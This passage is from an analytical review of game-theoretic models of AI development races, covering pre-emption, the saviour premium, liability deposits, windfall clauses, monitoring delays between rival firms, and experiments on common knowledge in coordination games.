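Tan, who thanks two of the RAND report's authors for their comments, replies to this point in the May 2026 version. He says the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate, while his own describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". His position is coherent, but it assumes the rival's behaviour, which is the point in dispute. He also allows that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would go back to weighing the prize against the danger.

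A better argument for his pessimism is that the prize may keep growing. Suppose V is sure to rise past 262.5 while π stays at 0.8. From then on, each side would deploy even if its rival never did. Both sides can foresee this, and each would rather deploy shortly before that point than be second. They then keep undercutting each other by planning to deploy earlier, until they are back at V = 12.5. Two sides that wait at V = 100 therefore need a reason to believe that neither will deploy later, such as an agreement that will still hold when the prize is larger.

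Fear of a race can lead rivals to delay instead of starting one. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) finds that two rival firms may invest later than they would if they cooperated, because each fears that its own investment would start a patent race. In Tan's model, the first side to deploy has no need to fear a rival's reaction, because its deployment ends the game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume at any time, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

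The cancellation also requires the rival's AGI to be exactly as dangerous as one's own. In Tan's model, safety improves with time, so a rival that deploys later deploys more safely. If the rival spends 43 percent longer on research, its chance of safety is 0.9 instead of 0.8. The side that waits then expects a payoff of −100, which is better than the −130 from deploying first at V = 100. Even if the rival is certain to deploy, the danger cancels completely only if the rival will deploy almost immediately.

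In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), the shared danger deters companies only partly. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and each company's haste adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. A company bears only a third of the harm that its haste does to the group, so it slows down too little. In Gan's main scenario, all three spend 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals reduce their spending to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6 percent. One company's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, which is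 modest but more than Tan's model allows.

The value of 0 for "nobody deploys" is also open to dispute. Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because people alive today will die without the medical advances it might bring. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only their interests count. Suppose a side values "nobody deploys" at −150 instead of 0. At V = 100, it would rather deploy and expect −130 than have neither side ever deploy. Two sides that think this way are in a prisoner's dilemma, although they may fear the same catastrophe as everyone else.

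### When each side thinks it is the safer builder

So far both sides have had the same chance of building a safe AGI. If a side believes that its own chance, π_self, is higher than its rival's, π_rival, the catastrophe no longer cancels. With S at 0, Tan gives the advantage of being first as

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

He calls the last term the saviour premium. If a side thinks its system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.7 chance, the gap of 0.1 adds 100 to the advantage when D is 1,000, and 200 when D is 2,000. The danger now gives the side more reason to deploy. In the worked case, a gap of 0.01 lowers the pre-emption threshold to 0. A side that was sure its rival was about to deploy would then deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

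The premium also means that a side may need more than a little trust in its rival before it waits, even when the danger is very great. Waiting is better only if the side is confident enough that its rival will never deploy. The table shows how confident it must be when V = 100 and its own chance of safety is 0.8.

| Loss from catastrophe, D | Thinks both are equally safe | Thinks its rival's chance is 0.7 |
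|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 3.5% | 36% |

The required confidence falls towards zero in the middle column as the danger grows, but it never falls below a third in the last column. A side that sees a 20 percent risk in its own system and a 30 percent risk in its rival's will not drop out of the race unless it has considerable trust in its rival, even if it cares only about avoiding extinction.

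Tan finds this belief among the heads of AI companies. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's founding of xAI to counter competitors he considered misaligned. He also cites Sam Altman's argument that AGI led by democracies is the only hedge against authoritarian versions, but this example fits less well because it is mainly about who should hold power, not whose system is less likely to escape control.

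Tan presents his formula as a version of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem, in which several people can each take some action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and it does not matter which of them acts. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the action happens if even one person is too optimistic. This problem differs from Tan's because nobody in it needs to feel superior.

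Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would make the mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten. So if ten developers each released a system once they judged it safe enough, the world's safety would depend on the judgment of the most optimistic one.

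Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that combines this problem with fear of a rival. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

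A careful person can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Before acting, she considers that if she were the only one in favour, her estimate would probably be too high. In one of the paper's examples, a person deciding alone should act whenever her estimate is above 0, but one of four people deciding separately should act only if hers is at least 1. A developer could likewise treat its rivals' decision not to deploy as evidence that deployment is dangerous. This advice is for people who want what is best for everyone, and a company that also wants the prize has a reason to ignore it.

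### Would sharing opinions end the disagreement?

If A thinks its system is safer than B's and B thinks the opposite, at least one of them is wrong. They might hope to settle the matter by sharing what they know. A theorem in Aumann's 1976 paper, which also defines common knowledge, seems to support this hope. It concerns two people with the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns different things and updates their probability of some event. If the updated probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal.

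The proof uses the set of states that Aumann's procedure collects, starting from the true one. If it is common knowledge that A puts the probability at 30 percent, A would give that number in every state in the set, whatever evidence A had there, so the average probability over the whole set must be 30 percent. B's number must also equal the average over this set, and since A and B share a prior, the average is the same for both and their numbers must be equal.

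Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, they may have to exchange revised estimates several times, but they will end up agreeing. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduced, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

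A and B can each know the other's opinion and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely states, in which the event, here that A's system is the safer one, holds in states 1 and 4. A can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and B can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, A puts the probability of the event at one half and B puts it at one third, and each can work out the other's number. The disagreement can persist because B thinks the state might be 3, in which case A would not know B's number. If B announces its one third, A can rule out state 4. A would then drop to zero if the state were 3, so when A says it is still at one half, B learns that the state is not 3 and moves to one half too.

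Rivals in a race would find it hard to meet the theorem's conditions. Aumann writes that stated opinions become common knowledge if the two people trust each other, but each developer would gain by exaggerating its own safety. In the worked case at V = 100, if B believed that its own chance of safety was 0.7 and A's was 0.8, B would rather let A deploy first. A would therefore gain by convincing B of those figures.

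The shared prior, which Harsanyi's single lottery also assumes, is doubtful too. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", though he thought this might be because each suspects the other of biased reasoning. He added that exchanging opinions helps people whose information differs, but not people with "innate" differences in their priors. Bostrom and colleagues also call the assumption of identical priors problematic. Two people who start with different beliefs about a coin's bias would nearly agree after seeing a thousand tosses. Nobody has a comparable record of AGI deployments, so two developers who start with different views of their own safety could study the same tests and still disagree.

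Even if the two sides agreed that their systems were equally safe, the race would not necessarily stop. The saviour premium would disappear, but Tan's original threshold of 12.5 would remain.

### Changing the payoffs instead

Tan concludes that voluntary agreements to pause will probably fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes two remedies that would change them, the first of which is private liability. Before deploying, a developer would have to put a large sum into an escrow account or catastrophe bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the side that deploys bears this cost, so it does not cancel out the way a shared loss does. In his formula, a deposit of 2D raises the pre-emption threshold to the planner's level. In the worked case, a deposit of 2,000 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 512.5.

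Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but regards smaller deposits as a step in the right direction. His design may need less money than he thinks. In his formula, the developer loses its deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but under the rule he describes, it would lose the deposit whenever it deployed without a certificate. A guaranteed loss of 400 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 2,000. A more serious problem is that the players in his model are sovereign states, and there is no higher authority to hold their money.

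The second remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, the winner would have to give part of its gains to the others. If the second side gets half, being first has no advantage and neither side wants to pre-empt. A smaller share does surprisingly little against a rival that is sure to deploy, but much more if the rival might hold back:

| Remedy | Pre-emption threshold | Confidence in the rival needed to wait at V = 100 |
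|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 35% |
| Deposit of 200 | 62.5 | 15% |
| Second side gets 25% | 25 | 17% |
| Second side gets 40% | 62.5 | 4% |
| Deposit of 200, and second side gets 40% | 312.5 | none |

Sharing alone would reach the planner's threshold only if the second side got about 49 percent. But a promise to share is hard to believe if the winner will be as powerful as Tan expects, because the loser could not enforce it. Gan considers sharing before anyone has won, with every company publishing its advances immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each bears the full harm that its own research adds, so they slow to the pace that is best for them all. Gan notes that in practice companies would publish late, keep some research private, and worry about foreign rivals reading the rest.

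Gan also compares the two forces that Tan's remedies would weaken. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Making each company count all the harm its own speed does lowers it from 75 to 33 percent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the second change helps more. It achieves 80 percent of what a common rule would, compared with 69 percent for the first. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at an assumed speed, so these figures cannot show which remedy would work better in reality.

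Some remedies require the two sides to agree more closely about the danger than others do. If one side puts D at 100 and the other at 1,000, they will want deposits of 200 and 2,000. Under Tan's formula, they will want the second side to get 40 and 49 percent of the prize, a much smaller gap. An equal split removes the reason to pre-empt, whatever either side believes about the danger. But a side that sees little danger and expects to win would have little reason to sign, because it would be giving up half the prize for almost nothing.

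## Does seeing what the rival is doing make restraint easier?

A side that could see into its rival's laboratories might learn how capable the rival is and whether the rival has slowed down. In models of AI races, knowing a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous. Seeing that a rival has slowed down usually makes restraint easier, but in one model, getting news faster can lead to a race that would otherwise have been avoided.

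### Knowing how capable the rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that give up safety for speed. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

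A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

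If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Range of capability µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
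|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

At high enmity, knowing the rival's capability does the most harm when capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a large µ). A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When teams know both capabilities, the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, which can happen at any level of capability. The last row shows that openness can also make a race safer if the teams care less about losing.

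Ignorance is safest in all four rows, but nobody can choose it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers had little idea of their own capability because nobody knew which approach would work. Today, companies that train and test large models know far more about their own progress.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two states the same choice between safety and speed but adds luck, with a number m for how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

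They found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up and the leader knows it, while two states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on m. In the case they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

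The value of m has a large effect when two equally capable states know they are level. By the formulas in the paper, each chooses a safety level of 2/(0.9m), up to a maximum of 1. This is only 0.11 at m = 20, but 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3. Safety rises as m falls because luck then matters more and cutting corners helps less. A state that can't see its rival responds less to a change in m, because it doesn't know whether the race is close.

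Nobody has measured m for AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, technological uncertainty σ corresponds to 1/m, so their main example has m = 10, and doubling the uncertainty lowers m to 5. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when developers can see clearly how resources turn into results. Their example is fission research. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results around 1940, but once it became clear how much uranium a bomb needed, the United States could forecast when it would have one, and research became secret and rushed.

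They also offer four historical cases:

| | Rival close | Rival far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match them. By contrast, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states such as Argentina and Brazil know how far behind the nuclear powers they are and have not tried to catch up.

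The missile case fits less well. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might have given up if the Soviet lead had been real and visible, but the Americans already believed they were far behind when they sped up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the laboratory. In an exploratory analysis, participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or had just seen their opponent choose it, although the risk they took was only to themselves.

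Before they learn who is ahead, rivals can also weaken the incentive to cut corners by promising that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and every firm values a donated dollar 60 percent as much as the winner values a dollar it keeps. The promise then has the same effect on safety as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.625, and a leader ahead by 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues found that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the promise after learning each other's capabilities, but they assume that the winner will keep its word.

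### Seeing a rival hold back

In all these models, each side chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does. If each side can respond, some of the doubts that started races in these models no longer matter.

In the running example, suppose A chooses first and cannot change its mind, and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A holds back and B is alarmed, B will hold back too, because that gives it 60 instead of 36. B doesn't need to know why A held back or what A thinks of it. A only has to judge how likely B is to be alarmed. By holding back, A gets 60 if B is alarmed and 4 if it isn't. If A races, B will race too and A will get 20. A should therefore hold back if it thinks the probability that B is alarmed is above about 0.29.

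When the two sides chose at the same time, two alarmed sides both raced if each saw a 0.3 probability that the other was alarmed. They also raced if each knew the other was alarmed but thought its own alarm was doubted. In either case, both would hold back if one side could first make a lasting choice that the other could see.

Real developers don't take turns, and one that stops first may have to wait before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this problem with two firms that develop a technology over time. Both advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

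When a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing raises the firm's future profits at some rate and exposes them to disaster at another, called the hazard rate. The firm should stop when the hazard rate reaches the growth rate of its profits.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. Let the hazard rate start at 0.1 a year, which means a chance of disaster of about 10 percent in a year, and grow at a rate of 40 percent a year. (These numbers are made up.) The race then passes through three stages:

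- For the first 2.3 years, the hazard rate is below 0.25. The firms earn more by advancing together than by stopping together.
- From then until the end of year 4, it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Both firms would gain if both stopped, but each would keep going if the other stopped. They are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- After year 4, it is above 0.5. Each firm would rather stop if the other does, so they are in a coordination game.

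Fudenberg and Koh proved that no equilibrium carries the technology past the start of the last stage if each firm sees at once when the other stops, and if it is common knowledge that both are rational. The proof works backwards from what a lone firm would do:

1. If B has stopped and A is still going at the end of year 4, A stops, because the hazard rate has caught up with the growth rate.
2. If both are still going, A knows that B will see A stop and will then be alone. By the first step, B will stop at once.
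3. A can therefore bring about a joint stop by stopping itself. Going on would be worse for A even if B's technology stood still, so A stops.

Endless mutual racing is therefore not an equilibrium here, though it remains one in the running example. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, nobody can respond to the first deployment.

Firms that stop by a definite point can still stop too late. In the example, the chance of a disaster before the end of year 4 is 63 percent. If the firms could bind themselves to stop after 2.3 years, which would be best for both, the chance would be 31 percent. Seeing each other does not help them in the prisoner's dilemma stage, because each knows that if it stopped, the other would see this and carry on. The firms also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they also counted the harm to everyone else,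 they would have reason to stop sooner.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The detection rate ω measures transparency, and the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

Their numerical example begins when the danger is already high enough for both firms to prefer a joint stop. The hazard rate λ is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25, and it discounts future profits at a rate r of 0.1. (The paper does not say that the unit of time is a year, but it makes the numbers easier to follow. The numbers also break a condition the paper states, that r should be above α − β,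 but all the payoffs are still finite because the hazard shrinks the value of the future too.)

As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, its payoffs are:

- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race for ever
- 0.74 if it stops now and its rival never does

A firm that stops first risks ending up with 0.74. Until its rival notices, its own technology stands still, the rival takes its customers, and the danger continues. If news is slow enough, stopping first is worth less than racing for ever, and both firms racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. This happens when the detection rate is below

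rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example. The average delay would have to be longer than 15 years, so even poor monitoring would be enough here. A smaller danger makes the test harder to pass. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, a delay of more than 7 years would be enough to sustain the race. Below the minimum detection rate, stopping together is also still an equilibrium.

Above it, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each would still like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains a small lead. With an average delay of one month, stopping second is worth about 0.5 more than stopping first, but a month of racing together lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6. Neither can gain much by holding out, so the race continues only briefly past the ideal stopping point, and faster detection shortens that time.

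### When the rival may never stop

All this assumes that each firm is certain its rival would stop after seeing it stop. Fudenberg and Koh next gave each firm a chance of being "crazy", meaning that it never stops. Each firm knows whether it is crazy itself, and both know the probability that a firm is. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust as the odds that the rival is rational rather than crazy, so a trust of 0.09 means a probability of about 8 percent.

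Suppose news takes four years to arrive on average. There are then three zones of trust:

- Below about 7 percent, two rational firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 7 and 30 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they race for ever.
- Above about 30 percent, a rational firm would stop first if it were sure that its rival was waiting for it to do so. Both racing for certain is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

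At odds of 0.09, faster news first makes restraint harder, although one would expect it to make restraint easier in all three zones. The table shows what a rational firm can expect from four courses of action. "Stop together" and "wait for proof" assume that a rational rival stops now, and "stop first" assumes that the rival stops when the news reaches it.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever | Result for rational firms |
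|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | both stop or both race |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | both race |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | one can stop and the other follow |

A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can instead wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival is crazy, waiting keeps the firm from stopping alone. If the rival is rational, the firm loses by waiting because the danger lasts until the proof arrives, though quick detection makes that loss small. But if both firms wait for proof, neither ever stops.

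At these odds, joint stopping is no longer an equilibrium once the detection rate rises above about 0.43, which corresponds to a delay of 2.3 years. Restraint becomes possible again only when the rate reaches about 1.79, which corresponds to a delay of just under seven months. At that rate, news travels fast enough for one firm to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

Even this is a weak guarantee. Fudenberg and Koh proved an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms both race forever anyway. The limit is about 90 percent when detection takes six months and 30 percent when it is instant. If trust is below about 5 percent, no amount of transparency helps. That threshold would be 13 percent if the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1.

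In this example, faster detection destroys restraint only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting for proof becomes too tempting. Other numbers would give a different range, and nobody knows how much AI developers trust each other, so the example doesn't show that governments should avoid partial monitoring.

The result also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. A firm that could restart would lose less by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could then let firms stop earlier than their model allows, but could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise stop.

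They mention a more worrying case, in which systems already built remain dangerous after development stops. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the danger, so a firm stops when its growth rate falls below the hazard's yearly increase divided by the sum of r and the hazard rate. In the earlier example, where the hazard grew at 40 percent a year, that ratio never reaches 0.5, so the firms would never stop. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect.

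### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed from 0, a full pause, to 1, and change it at any time. Safety research raises the safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe, at a speed v between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this speed g, but here g is the first-mover gain in the running example.) There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard can grow with the firm's distance from the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

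The firms can either race at full speed all the time or pace themselves. When they pace themselves and are level, both advance at speed v along the threshold. If one firm is ahead and not too far above the threshold, it waits for the other to catch up.

Whether pacing works depends on the hazard. Take the simplest case, in which the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold:

| Hazard rate | With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
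|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | above 1 | only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard is below it, both firms would rather race than have both slow down, so they have no reason to cooperate, though the public might prefer that they slow down. The upper cutoff is the profit growth from its own progress that a firm gives up by slowing down.

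The middle range shows best what observation can do. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, r is 3, and each of two level firms has to choose once and for all. Their payoffs, as multiples of current profit, would be:

| Payoff to one firm | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **It races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. As in the repeated version of the RAND model, observation can make restraint stable, because if one firm speeds up, its rival will too, and the first firm will get 0.345 instead of the 0.400 from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh proved that, when the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff, the threat of racing can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

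Racing remains an equilibrium in the middle range too, and one firm cannot end it by slowing down first. In one of the paper's cases, the hazard grows with distance and a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then speeds up again because the rival has raced throughout. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately, because it gave up its lead for only a short period of safety. Above the upper cutoff, a short period of safety is worth more to a leader than the lead, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

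Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms have to give up less speed. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, which puts a hazard of 0.9 well inside the range where only pacing survives. Greater patience can also help, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. They assume that the model earns nothing and creates no risk until it is deployed. This is a strong assumption, because a company may already be using the model for its own research.

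If firms see each other's actions only after a lag, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen. By the time its rival finds out, it has a lead that the rival can't close, even by racing. In the middle range, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that works is about 0.6 units of time, which would give a cheat a lead of 0.3. With a hazard of 0.7, it is only about 0.2. Below the lower cutoff, pacing can't last however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would not want to race ahead of safety research even if nobody could see it.

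Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators working inside a company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. Whether rivals would accept and believe these reports depends on how verification works in practice.

In this model, better observation never makes pacing harder. The firms begin by keeping pace, and each watches for signs that the other has broken away, so quick detection makes cheating less profitable. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms begin by racing, and each watches for a sign that the other has stopped. Quick detection there also means that a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If so, monitoring would be safer to set up before a race begins.

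### If the sides also disagree about the danger

Both papers treat the hazard as a known function of technology. The firms may be unsure what their rival is doing or whether it is rational, but they are certain about the stakes. If the two sides were unsure about the stakes, the "crazy" firm could represent a rival that sees little danger, because such a rival would also keep racing when the other side stopped. Trust can then be read as the probability that the rival is alarmed.

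The stand-in is imperfect because in it both firms know the odds that the other is alarmed. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is alarmed. In the example with a four-year delay, that is enough for A to take part in a joint stop, provided that an alarmed B stops too. But if A suspects that B sees only a 5 percent chance that A is alarmed, A will expect B to race and will race itself. Doubts about the other side's beliefs can therefore still prevent a joint stop on an agreed date.

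Stopping first avoids this problem. If B is alarmed and sees that A has stopped, it will stop too, whatever it previously thought about A. A needs to be confident only that B is alarmed and will notice. The confidence required falls as the delay shortens, from about 30 percent if news takes four years to arrive to 11 percent if it takes one year and 5 percent if it takes a month. Fast, reliable observation can therefore partly substitute for common knowledge, but only if one side is willing to stop first.

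## What have experiments found about common knowledge and shared catastrophe?

Many predictions of the models above depend on how far people reason about each other's beliefs. Experimenters have tested parts of the theory on volunteers who play for small sums. In some experiments, they varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. In others, they gave a group a shared loss to avert and varied what its members knew about the danger.

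### Private, shared and common knowledge

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) describes four experiments with 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played online in pairs, one as a butcher and the other as a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit. They could earn more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made hot dog buns, but only when the price of hot dogs was high. On those days the game is a stag hunt, and working alone corresponds to racing.

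The experimenters varied how the players learned that the price was high. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes four versions, told here from the baker's side:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the baker but not the butcher.
- **Shared knowledge:** the messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
- **Deeper shared knowledge:** the butcher did know that the baker knew, but not that the baker knew that the butcher knew.
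- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

About 10 percent of participants tried the joint venture with private knowledge, just under half with either kind of shared knowledge, and about 90 percent with common knowledge.

The loudspeaker had as large an effect as the theory suggests, but the intermediate results are harder to explain. In the simpler shared version, the butcher has no reason to expect buns and will probably work alone. A baker who thinks this through should work alone too, as the alarmed sides did when each thought the other doubted its alarm. Yet nearly half the participants took the risk of trying to work together.

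Partial knowledge could also be the most dangerous kind for a cautious side. Suppose two sides with the same kind of knowledge each choose independently at these rates, taking "just under half" as 45 percent:

| Knowledge | Each side tries to cooperate | Both do | Only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| Shared | 45% | 20% | 50% |
| Common | 90% | 81% | 18% |

With shared knowledge, one side would hold back alone in half of all pairs, which gives that side the worst payoff in the running example.

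*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas et al., 2019) reviews experiments that found the same sensitivity in other settings, such as when bystanders decide whether to help or people judge charitable acts. In one experiment on embarrassment, participants sang an Adele song while watching a panel of judges on video. They were much more embarrassed if they believed the judges knew that the singer could see them. In another experiment, participants read stories about a bribe, a threat or a sexual advance. If the speaker only hinted, participants became less sure at each further step of what one character thought the other was thinking, but if the speaker was blunt, they stayed certain at every step.

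Steven Pinker worked on many of these experiments. Another team, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), found a less reassuring result in three experiments with 802 participants. Pairs played a game in which they needed common knowledge of a fact to coordinate on the highest payoff. Participants acted as though they had common knowledge when they had only a few levels of shared knowledge, even though mistakes carried large penalties.

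The two sets of results are compatible if people can tell a public announcement from a private message but are poor at tracking the levels of shared knowledge in between. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports something close to this. Participants correctly inferred from public events that everyone understood everyone else, but they sometimes inferred this when it was not true, or confused who knew what. A government could make the same mistake after a few private exchanges with a rival, and hold back because it wrongly thinks the two sides understand each other.

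### Small private differences

The baker can't be sure that the butcher has all the news. In a global game, everyone has the news, but each player has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared coordination games in which all players had the same information with games in which each had private information.

In theory, behaviour should differ greatly between common and private information, because common information allows two equilibria, while small errors in private information leave only one. Experimenters found only small differences. Players with common information settled on cut-offs somewhat closer to the outcome best for everyone, and players with private information came closer to the single outcome the theory predicts. The point at which players coordinated was about equally predictable in both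 cases. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, behaviour moved in the direction the theory predicts.

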